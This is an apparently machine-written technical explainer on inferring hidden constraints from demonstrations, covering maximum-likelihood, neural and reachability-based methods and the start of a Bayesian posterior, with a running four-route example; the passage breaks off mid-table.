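# Inferring Constraints from Behaviour: Maximum-Likelihood Estimates, Bayesian Posteriors and Worst-Case Set Bounds

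## What can be learned about a constraint from watching an agent

Constraint inference uses records of an agent's behaviour to work out what the agent had to avoid. Researchers in robotics and machine learning also call it inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. In constraint inference, the observer usually knows the goal already and infers the prohibitions.

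Engineers can often state what they want a machine to achieve but not everything it must avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it. Such terrain is hard to define in a formula, but a skilled driver steers around it, so recordings of the driving are evidence of where it is. A driver in a hurry probably had a reason for passing up a short cut, but may have passed up a detour only because it was longer.

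### Decision problems and constraints

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a reward for taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. An agent moving through the process produces a trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of its states and actions, with total reward

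$$R(\xi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

The nominal model is the decision problem as the observer knows it, before the unknown constraint is added. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may face a speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that can reach only 4 m/s². The observer wants to infer these tighter limits, whether they come from law or from physics. The evidence is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an agent that knows and respects the constraint.

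A hard constraint is a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs. Imposing it removes those pairs from the available actions and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. To forbid a state, an action or a feature (such as being within a metre of a wall), $C$ must include every pair that has it.

A constrained MDP allows something looser. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an MDP with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict the choice of policy. In the usual notation a cost function $c$ assigns a non-negative cost to each state-action pair, and the agent must keep the expected total within a limit $\epsilon$:

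$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is a hard constraint again. With $\epsilon>0$ it is a soft one, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agent may then enter a very high-cost state if the chance of getting there is small enough. Some methods infer soft constraints. For example, *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents one for constraints that the agent satisfies on average per episode. A single visit by the demonstrator proves that a state is permitted if the constraint is hard, but if it is soft, the visit proves only that the state's cost and the chance of reaching it together stayed within the limit.

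### Four routes to a goal

A small example with a hard constraint is enough to compare the methods. An agent has to reach a goal by one of four routes, each through a different cell. The reward of a route is the negative of its cost.

| Route through | Cost | Times taken in n demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 0 |
| c | 4 | n |
| d | 5 | 0 |

Cell c must be permitted, since the agent goes through it. Any subset of the other three cells may be forbidden, which gives eight hypotheses: nothing, {a}, {b}, {d}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {a, b, d}. These form the hypothesis class, the collection of constraints under consideration. Every time, the agent has passed up two lower-cost routes and one higher-cost route. What has the observer learned about each of a, b and d?

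### Models of the demonstrator

We can't infer a constraint from an agent's behaviour without assuming something about how the agent chooses. If it picked at random from the permitted routes, for example, the costs of the routes would be irrelevant to the inference.

An optimal demonstrator always takes the best permitted trajectory, so it would go through a every time unless a were forbidden, in which case it would go through b. Most of the field therefore infers that if a better trajectory was available and the agent did not take it, something must have ruled it out. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) samples trajectories that score better than the demonstrated one and treats each as a violation of the unknown constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026)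 applies the same idea. It fits a model of the system's motion to safe expert trajectories, uses the model to generate nearby trajectories with more reward, and gives these to the learner as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour. It assumes only local optimality, meaning that the demonstration must be better than nearby permitted trajectories but need not be the best overall.

People rarely drive or walk optimally, so Chou and colleagues also allow a boundedly suboptimal demonstrator. Its cost is at most $(1+\delta)$ times the lowest permitted cost:

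$$\text{cost}(\xi^*)\le \text{cost}(\xi)\le(1+\delta)\,\text{cost}(\xi^*).$$

On the four routes with nothing forbidden, $\delta=0.5$ allows any cost up to 3, so the agent may take a or b. With $\delta=1$ the limit rises to 4, and the agent may go through c even though no other route is blocked. Slack in the model therefore reduces what the observer can learn. After a demonstration of cost $k$, only trajectories with a cost below $k/(1+\delta)$ are certain to break the constraint, and Chou and colleagues warn that a large $\delta$ can leave little to learn. For human steering in a driving simulator, they used a graded version. They treated any trajectory with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and decreased the probability linearly from 1 at 90% to 0 at the demonstration's own cost.

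A Boltzmann demonstrator makes mistakes of every size, with large ones rarer than small ones. It takes each permitted trajectory with probability

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

and never takes a forbidden one. Here $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all trajectories that $C$ permits, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent pursues reward: at $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal demonstrator. Scobee and Sastry use this model for deterministic MDPs, where an action always has the same result. With nothing forbidden it gives the following for the four routes.

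| Route | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (cost 2) | 25% | 64% | 95% |
| b (cost 3) | 25% | 24% | 4.7% |
| c (cost 4) | 25% | 9% | 0.24% |
| d (cost 5) | 25% | 3% | 0.01% |

A constraint affects the agent's choices through the sum $Z(C)$. If a and b are forbidden, their terms drop out of the sum, and c and d share all the probability, with 73% and 27% respectively at $\beta=1$. The constraint removes the options that competed with c and d but does not change the agent's relative preference for c over d.

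### Why there is no unique answer

Suppose the demonstrator is optimal. It goes through c every time, whether the true constraint is {a, b} or {a, b, d}, because even when d is allowed, it prefers the route through c, at 4, to the route through d, at 5. More demonstrations of this task cannot separate the two hypotheses, since they differ only over d, which an optimal agent never enters.

This feature persists in larger problems, even when the observer sees several tasks. Chou and colleagues used a five-by-five grid containing a forbidden U-shape, so the observer starts with $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million, possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations of shortest paths between different points, read only as proof that the visited cells are safe, leave 256 sets. Assuming that the demonstrations are optimal, so that every shorter path must cross at least one forbidden cell, cuts the 256 to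 3. The observer cannot narrow these down further, because the three sets differ over two cells and no task exists in which a shorter path passes through just one of them.

Ambiguity also arises right beside the forbidden states. A car can be so close to a tree, and moving so fast, that neither braking nor steering will prevent a collision. It has not hit anything yet, but no competent driver gets into that position. Qadri and colleagues compare an expert who avoids only collisions with one who avoids both collisions and every state from which a collision is inevitable, a set that control engineers call the backward reachable tube. They prove that the two experts have exactly the same best policies. A policy that never collides never enters a state from which a collision is inevitable, and a policy that avoids the whole tube avoids collisions because the tube includes them. Safe demonstrations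 therefore cannot show which of the avoided states are collisions and which only lead inevitably to one.

The trees stay where they are when the driver changes cars, but the doomed region shrinks with better brakes and grows with worse ones. A constraint learned from one car may therefore be needlessly strict for a car that brakes better and too lax for one that brakes worse. Scobee and Sastry deliberately build a version of this region into their method. Whenever a constraint leaves some state without any permitted action, they also forbid the actions that lead there with certainty, and they repeat this step until nothing changes.

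A common way to choose among constraints that explain the same behaviour is to adopt a convention. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) looks for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the expert's behaviour. It uses policies that earn more than the expert's to locate violations, while policies that earn less add nothing to the forbidden set. On the four routes, this convention would leave d permitted. The convention is reasonable for many purposes, but it does not follow from the demonstrations, because the largest set of prohibitions could explain the same n trips equally well under the optimal model.

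Everything so far assumes a known reward. Scobee and Sastry note that in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so behaviour alone cannot determine the reward. Leaving both the reward and the constraint unknown adds to the ambiguity, and Liu and colleagues explain that methods in this field assume an observable reward so that the target is well defined. If the agent goes to c simply because it likes the view there, the observer cannot learn from its trips whether a and b are forbidden.

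When many hypotheses fit the demonstrations, one can report the maximum-likelihood constraint, which is the hypothesis that makes the demonstrations most probable. Another option is to report a posterior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability given the demonstrations. A third is to report guaranteed bounds, which describe what all the hypotheses consistent with the demonstrations permit and what they all forbid.

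### Whether a penalty can stand in for a constraint

One objection to inferring constraints at all is that an agent that avoids a and b behaves like one that dislikes them. Perhaps the observer could skip constraints, represent the prohibition as a penalty in the reward, and use the well-developed tools of inverse reinforcement learning.

A constraint and a reward penalty are not equivalent ways of expressing a goal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs and shows that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot capture the goals in that class. The four routes illustrate this if we replace the hard constraint with a soft one. Suppose a and b each have a hazard of 1, c and d have none, and the limit on expected hazard is 0.5. The best policy tosses a fair coin to choose between a and c, for an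 average cost of 3. If we replace the limit with a penalty per unit of hazard, the agent always takes a when the penalty is below 2 and always takes c when it is above 2. At exactly 2 the two routes tie, and the coin toss is one of infinitely many optimal policies.

For learning from demonstrations, though, the gap may matter less. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) starts from the standard formulation, which nests searches for a cost function $c$, a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets its weight, and a policy that does well on $r-\lambda c$. The paper points out that if the class of cost functions contains every positive multiple of its members, then $\lambda c$ is already in the class and the search for $\lambda$ is redundant. The problem then reduces to inverse reinforcement learning with a known part of the reward held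 fixed.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simplification on five simulated robots whose constraints mostly limit the robot's position along one axis. Their plain version violated the constraint in fewer episodes than the usual method with a multiplier, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four summary statistics. A version with added regularisation, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets also collected significantly more reward before the first violation, on all four. Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is better in general, because results varied considerably between runs and the methods being compared trained the policy with different algorithms. They do make a good case that the multiplier's benefits had not justified the added complexity.

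All of those tests took place in the environment where the learning happened. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when a learned penalty is used in a different environment. In their example, an expert can take a path with reward 2 that crosses an unsafe state or a safe path with reward 1, and takes the safe one. A penalty of $1+\beta$ on the unsafe state explains this choice for any $\beta>0$, because it reduces the unsafe path's value to $1-\beta$ (here $\beta$ is a margin, unrelated to the Boltzmann parameter). In a second environment, the unsafe path has reward $2+\beta$ and the safe one $1-\beta$. The same penalty leaves the unsafe path with a value of 1, so the agent takes it. A hard constraint would have kept the agent out of the unsafe state in both environments, because it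 applies regardless of the reward.

Yue and colleagues found the same thing in four grid worlds. They doubled the rate of random moves from 5% to 10% and raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Penalties learned under the old conditions produced unsafe policies under the new ones, while learned constraints drove violations to zero. The upper bound they derive for the number of samples is larger for constraints than for penalties by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. Their safety guarantee covers only state-action pairs that count as violations in both environments, and it does not hold for soft constraints.

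The two results can be reconciled. Hugessen and colleagues had already noted that a function learned as a penalty can be transferred as a constraint if one finds a new multiplier for the new task. Yue and colleagues tested penalties carried over at their old size. So the damage seems to come from keeping the penalty's size fixed, and an observer can still use the simpler method of learning the function as a penalty, then enforce it as a constraint.

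On the four routes, penalties of 2.5 on a and 2 on b reproduce the demonstrations exactly, because the costs of a, b, c and d become 4.5, 5, 4 and 5, and c has the lowest. If roadworks then raise the cost of c to 6, an agent using these penalties takes a. An agent that treats a and b as closed has to choose between c at 6, which it knows is permitted, and d at 5, which no demonstration has used.

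## The single most likely constraint

In the four-route example, whether d is open matters once c becomes expensive. One way to decide whether it is open is to choose the constraint that makes the recorded trips most probable. Scobee and Sastry showed how to compute this constraint in deterministic decision problems, and later researchers extended their method to problems with random outcomes, continuous motion, or demonstrators with different goals.

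### How a constraint changes the probability of the demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry use the Boltzmann demonstrator, whose formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. An observer who follows this principle picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, and entropy measures the spread. Suppose the observer knows which trajectories $C$ permits and knows the agent's average reward $\bar R$, but nothing else. The task is then to maximise

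$$-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\xi P(\xi)=1,\quad \sum_\xi P(\xi)R(\xi)=\bar R,$$

with all sums running over the permitted trajectories. Give the first condition a multiplier $\lambda$ and the second a multiplier $\beta$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\xi)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\xi)-1+\lambda+\beta R(\xi)=0,$$

so $P(\xi)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$. The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 supplies the denominator $Z(C)$, the partition function. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reason to accept the principle. Suppose an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, and the observer pays a penalty for giving low probability to what then happens. The maximum-entropy distribution keeps the expected penalty as small as possible.

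If the $n$ demonstrations are independent, their joint probability is

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}$$

when $C$ permits all of them, and zero otherwise. The product is the same for every constraint, because the observer takes the reward and the demonstrations as given. Only $Z(C)$ varies, and the likelihood rises as $Z(C)$ shrinks.

Let $m(C)$ be the probability that an agent with no added constraint would take a trajectory that $C$ forbids. Forbidding those trajectories removes exactly that share of the partition function, so $Z(C)=(1-m(C))\,Z(\varnothing)$ and

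$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{P(\mathcal D\mid\varnothing)}{(1-m(C))^{n}}.$$

The maximum-likelihood constraint rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints in the hypothesis class are equally probable beforehand, so the maximum-likelihood constraint is also the most probable one given the demonstrations.

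For the four routes at $\beta=1$, the eight hypotheses give these numbers.

| Constraint | Expected behaviour removed, m(C) | Chance that one trip goes through c |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.087 |
| {d} | 0.032 | 0.090 |
| {b} | 0.237 | 0.114 |
| {b, d} | 0.269 | 0.119 |
| {a} | 0.644 | 0.245 |
| {a, d} | 0.676 | 0.269 |
| {a, b} | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| {a, b, d} | 0.913 | 1 |

The likelihood of $n$ trips is the value in the last column raised to the power $n$. After ten trips it is about 0.04 for {a, b} and still 1 for {a, b, d}.

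### The best fit forbids everything unseen

The constraint {a, b, d} is the most likely because it leaves the agent no choice. The same happens whenever the hypothesis class contains every set of state-action pairs. Forbidding another pair that the demonstrations do not use can only remove expected behaviour, so the likelihood cannot fall. Scobee and Sastry point out that the optimum is then always to forbid every state-action pair that does not occur in the demonstrations. An agent that obeys this constraint can take only actions that the demonstrator has already taken in the same state.

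The paper describes three ways to limit the inferred constraint. The first is to restrict the hypothesis class to a library of plausible constraints. The second is to add a penalty for the constraint's size to the objective, which amounts to a prior in favour of few prohibitions, but the number of combinations to search then grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. The third, which the paper adopts, is to build the constraint up from small pieces and stop early.

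The estimated constraint can depend on whether a size penalty is subtracted from $\log m(C)$ or from the log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues give the penalised objective as $\log m(C)-\alpha|C|$, where $|C|$ is the size of the constraint and $\alpha$ is the penalty per element. Without the penalty, maximising $m(C)$ is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, but adding the penalty to both can lead to different constraints. At $\alpha=0.5$ on the four routes, maximising Liu and colleagues' objective forbids only a, and an agent that seeks the best permitted route then goes through b, which the demonstrator never did. Subtracting the same penalty from the log-likelihood of a single trip forbids both a and b.

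### Adding constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry's pieces are minimal constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. The algorithm starts with nothing forbidden and repeats four steps:

1. Compute how a Boltzmann demonstrator would behave under the constraints chosen so far.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute the share of trajectories that would touch it at least once.
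3. Discard candidates that any demonstration touches, and select the one with the largest share.
4. Add it if it improves the fit by more than a chosen threshold, and stop otherwise.

The second step requires a change to the standard algorithm for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which counts visits, so a trajectory that crosses a cell five times counts five times. Scobee and Sastry's version tracks, for each state and time, the proportion of trajectories that have already touched each candidate, so that no trajectory counts twice.

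Choosing the $i$ candidates that together remove the most behaviour is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. The greedy procedure comes with a guarantee, though. After $i$ additions it has removed at least

$$1-\Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^i$$

of the behaviour that the best set of $i$ candidates would remove. This fraction is 100% for one candidate, 75% for two and 70% for three, and falls towards 63%. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because likelihood depends on what remains. On the four routes the best pair removes 88% of expected behaviour and gives a trip through c a chance of 0.73. A pair that removed only three quarters as much would satisfy the bound with a chance of 0.26. The guarantee also concerns only the fit to the demonstrations and does not limit how many of the chosen constraints are false.

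For the stopping rule, Scobee and Sastry avoid the raw likelihood, since it shrinks with every extra demonstration. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the observed distribution of trajectories $P_{\mathcal D}$ to the predicted one $P_C$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_\xi P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)\log\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree. If a candidate would remove a share $q$ of the behaviour that the current constraints still allow, adding it lowers the divergence by

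$$-\log(1-q).$$

A threshold of 0.1 accepts a candidate constraint when more than 9.5% of expected trajectories would violate it and no demonstration does. A threshold of 0.5 requires more than 39%.

On the four routes at $\beta=1$, the first candidate is a, with 64% of expected trips and a gain of 1.03. With a closed, b has 67% of the remaining trips and a gain of 1.09. With both closed, d has 27% and a gain of 0.31, so the procedure forbids d at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.5. Stopping early is risky because gains can grow from one step to the next, as they do from a to b. At a threshold of 1.05, the procedure forbids nothing because a's gain of 1.03 is too small, even though a and b together gain 2.13.

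Whether we infer a constraint on d also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=3$ the agent would rarely choose d over c even if d were allowed, so d's gain drops to 0.05. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so we don't add d as a constraint.

### A simulated grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, can move in eight directions and prefers short paths. The true constraints include states, actions and features. Given 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected feature, action and state constraints that were all correct. Among others, it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move even if it could.

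They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging over ten independent draws. False positives (selected constraints that were not real) became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the divergence was very small but the false-positive rate was high, so a close fit to the data did not indicate that the constraints were right.

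The conversion from thresholds to percentages explains most of this pattern. If 10% of trajectories should cross a permitted cell, five demonstrations will all miss it with probability 59%, and the algorithm may then declare it forbidden. With a hundred demonstrations, the probability that all miss it falls to about 0.003%. But more data never helps the algorithm find a real constraint that only 2% of trajectories would touch, because the threshold does not change with the number of demonstrations.

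The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot cells and learned a reward from recordings made before the obstacle was there. They then looked only for forbidden cells. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but forbidding those was enough to make visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. With a lower threshold, it would have marked more of the obstacle but could also have marked more cells wrongly. A few such errors are unsurprising with so few people. If one walk in ten should cross a cell, there is a 19% chance that 16 independent walks will all miss it.

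The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. Suppose the agent makes 100 trips, 99 through c and one, by mistake, through a. Every hypothesis that forbids a now has a likelihood of zero, and the most likely of the rest is {b, d}, under which the agent would take a on 88% of its trips. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limit and suggest relaxing the requirement in future work. Anyone who checked the remaining KL divergence, about 2.05, would see the poor fit, but the stopping rule uses only the improvement from each new constraint.

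### When actions have uncertain results

The trajectory formula is exact only when each action has one possible result. If an action can have several results, weighting whole trajectories by their reward treats a lucky outcome as something the agent could have chosen. The *Primer* splits the entropy of a trajectory into the randomness of the environment and the randomness of the agent's choices given what it has seen so far. The second part, called the causal entropy, is the right quantity to maximise in a stochastic problem.

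McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the method on this basis. They compute values backwards from the end of the task:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E\,[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a\ \text{permitted}}e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent takes a permitted action with probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Adding a constraint lowers the value $V$ at the starting state, and the candidate that lowers it most makes the demonstrations most probable. One backward pass evaluates all candidates, so the computation grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as in the deterministic case.

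If every move has a small probability of slipping sideways, an agent can't guarantee that it will never enter a given state. McPherson and colleagues therefore attach to each dangerous state $x$ a limit $\psi(x)$ on the probability that any single action leads there. A limit of 0 is a hard prohibition, and a limit of 1 is no constraint. Lowering the limit never reduces the likelihood unless it rules out a demonstration, so the estimate of $\psi(x)$ is the largest risk of entering $x$ that the demonstrator took, unless that would leave some neighbouring state without any permitted action. The tendency to forbid everything unseen thus carries over to risk, and an expert who never had a reason to go near $x$ will appear to tolerate hardly any risk of entering it.

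The experiment used 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. The true and candidate state constraints all had the same known limit of 25%, so the experiment tested which constraints the algorithm selects, not how well it estimates risk tolerance. The first constraints the algorithm added raised the likelihood sharply. The gains fell off after the fourth, although the fifth was still correct. The sixth was false because the algorithm chose a spot on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered, and it missed real constraints further out.

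The methods so far need a finite list of states. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) builds such a list for systems that move continuously. It reports accurate results on pendulums with two- and four-dimensional states, including cases where the demonstrations covered only a small part of the state space.

### Constraints learned by neural networks

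A list of cells becomes unmanageable for a robot whose state consists of a hundred continuous numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which gives each state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps. The network's parameters move in the direction

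$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\pi_\zeta}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\xi)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\pi_\zeta$ is the behaviour of an agent trained under the current scores. The first term raises scores where the expert goes, and the second lowers them where the trained agent goes. Training alternates between the agent and the network. To discourage the network from forbidding everything unseen, Anwar and colleagues add a term that pushes scores towards 1.

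One of their tests is a racetrack on which the agent earns a reward each time it drives onto a golden tile. Without constraints, the agent drives back and forth on one tile instead of completing laps, but it matched an expert that drives round the track when given constraints learned from that expert. Learned constraints also led to a match with the expert for two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which can move backwards more easily than forwards but must not go more than three units behind the origin.

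Anwar and colleagues then transferred the constraint learned from the ant to a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward and to an ant with two disabled legs. Agents trained with it performed at expert level without violations. Agents trained with constraints from two comparison methods also committed no violations, but they received less reward than an agent trained without any constraint, because those methods had forbidden too much. All three methods would have looked equally good if judged by violations alone.

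Intermediate scores cause a further difficulty. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that judging whole trajectories can make an agent too cautious or too bold. A single step outside the demonstrations can make a whole trajectory count as unsafe, while a trajectory with enough reward can remain attractive even if the network's score leaves its safety uncertain. Suppose that in the four-route example the network scores route a at 0.5, which leaves open whether a is forbidden. At $\beta=1$ this halves the weight of route a, from 0.135 to 0.068. Route c has a weight of 0.018, so the agent still prefers a by almost four to one. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead judge individual steps and hold down the estimated value of steps outside the demonstrations.

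More recent work still uses a learned classifier. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains one to separate the states a learner visits from those an expert visits, then uses it to build a barrier function, which a controller can use to keep a system inside a safe region. Zhang and colleagues replace likelihood with conditions for local optimality, but still return one constraint. They tested their method on four simulated mazes, measuring the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions divided by the area covered by either. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for the main earlier method that also learns from fixed data. They counted the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden under every method, so the figures measure how well each method places the forbidden region but not how well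 it estimates the region's size.

Overlap is also a poor measure of safety. The highest overlap, 0.815, came from a maze with a round obstacle. A planner that used the learned map of this maze still spent 8% of its time steps in the forbidden region, while the same planner with the true map spent none there. Planners look for short paths, and the shortest path on a slightly wrong map tends to cross forbidden areas that the map shows as free.

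### Demonstrators with different preferences

Recordings often come from several people. If one likes hills and another avoids them, a method that assumes a single known reward can mistake a preference for a prohibition. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a fixed number of demonstrator types, each with its own reward but all under the same constraint. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, uses these probabilities to update each type's reward, and then adds constraints greedily, as Scobee and Sastry do. It repeats these steps a set number of times.

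In one test, ten trajectories came from an agent that prefers grass and ten from an agent that prefers rocks, and both had to avoid water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several dry cells that neither agent had visited. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues.

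That is a large improvement, but little of it comes from using separate types. When Shah and colleagues ran their algorithm with only one type, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs. The advantage over the older methods may come from learning the reward at all, which the one-type version also does.

Shah and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as arguably the most critical step, and cite a range of 0.01 to 2 from earlier work. A threshold of 0.01 forbids anything unseen that more than 1% of trajectories would be expected to touch, while a threshold of 2 raises that share to more than 86%. On the four routes at $\beta=1$, a threshold of 0.01 forbids a, b and d, and a threshold of 2 forbids nothing. In their tests, the highest threshold necessarily gave the fewest false positives, but it also lets real constraints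 go undetected.

### Learning where failure is unavoidable

An observer who sees only safe driving cannot tell whether the driver's rule is to avoid just the trees or the whole backward reachable tube, the set of states from which hitting a tree is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that a common learning procedure returns the tube.

The procedure trains a learner with no constraint and then fits a classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's. For each state $s$, the best possible classifier gives the score

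$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits $s$. Both choose with some randomness, so the learner visits every state sometimes and the expert visits every state outside the tube. Inside the tube the denominator is zero and the score is infinite, and everywhere else the score is finite. The learned forbidden set is therefore exactly the tube. With unlimited demonstrations that cover every safe state, forbidding everything unseen gives this set too. With fewer demonstrations, it also includes safe states that the expert happened not to visit.

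Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to steer around a circular obstacle under disturbances. One version of the car could change its speed and heading quickly, and the other only slowly. They computed the true tube for each version numerically and compared it with the constraint learned from about 200 demonstrations. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's was larger despite the identical obstacle. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered.

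How well a learned constraint fits a different car depends on both cars and on the planner. If the first car can stop and turn almost instantly, its tube is practically the obstacle itself, so the constraint suits any other car. If the first car is moderately agile and the new one is clumsy, the constraint is too lax only if the engineer assumes that the learned set contains every state from which the new car cannot avoid the obstacle. A planner that looks ahead is too cautious instead, because it must also avoid every state from which the new car would inevitably enter the first car's tube, even if the car could still miss the obstacle.

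Qadri and colleagues suggest that the field's common use of agile simulated robots has hidden the difference between the tube and the obstacle. They propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. Every tube contains the obstacle, so the intersection does too, and adding more agile vehicles brings it closer to the obstacle.

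### What a single answer cannot report

A maximum-likelihood estimate does not include how much more likely the chosen constraint is than the alternatives. After one trip on the four routes, {a, b, d} is only 1.37 times as likely as {a, b}. After ten trips the ratio is 23, and after a hundred it is about forty trillion. In all three cases, the greedy algorithm forbids d with a threshold of 0.1 and allows it with a threshold of 0.5. An engineer cannot tell from either output whether more trips would be worth collecting.

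The same problem arises when the constraint is a single number. Zhang and colleagues estimated how far back two simulated robots may go, using one demonstration for each. The true limit was −3.0 in both cases. Their estimates were −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for the other, while the earlier method gave −1.23 and −3.99. An estimate of −2.05 would keep the robot off almost a full unit of safe ground, and −3.99 would allow it onto about as much forbidden ground. None of the four estimates has a margin of error. The only sign that −2.05 might be wrong was that the demonstration fitted the conditions for optimality less well.

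A single constraint also does not distinguish well-supported conclusions from poorly supported ones. The constraint {a, b, d} closes all three cells, although reopening a would cut the chance of a trip through c from 1 to 0.12 and reopening d would cut it only to 0.73. The constraint {a, b} leaves both c and d open, although the agent has crossed c on every trip and d on none. If roadworks raise the cost of c to 6, an agent with the first constraint drives through c at that cost, and an agent with the second drives through d at a cost of 5.

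## A probability distribution over constraints

The greedy algorithm does not report how likely its verdict on d is to be wrong. A Bayesian method does, by giving every constraint in the hypothesis class a probability. It multiplies the prior probability of each constraint by the probability that the constraint gives to the demonstrations, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(C\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{P(\mathcal D\mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'}P(\mathcal D\mid C')\,P(C')}.$$

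Suppose that all eight constraints on the four routes are equally probable beforehand and that $\beta=1$. The probability of a trip through c ranges from 0.087 when nothing is forbidden to 1 when a, b and d are all forbidden. The eight probabilities add up to 2.655, and dividing each by this sum gives the posterior after one such trip.

| Constraint | Before | After 1 trip | After 5 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
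| nothing | 12.5% | 3.3% | under 0.01% |
| {d} | 12.5% | 3.4% | under 0.01% |
| {b} | 12.5% | 4.3% | under 0.01% |
| {b, d} | 12.5% | 4.5% | under 0.01% |
| {a} | 12.5% | 9.2% | 0.07% |
| {a, d} | 12.5% | 10.1% | 0.12% |
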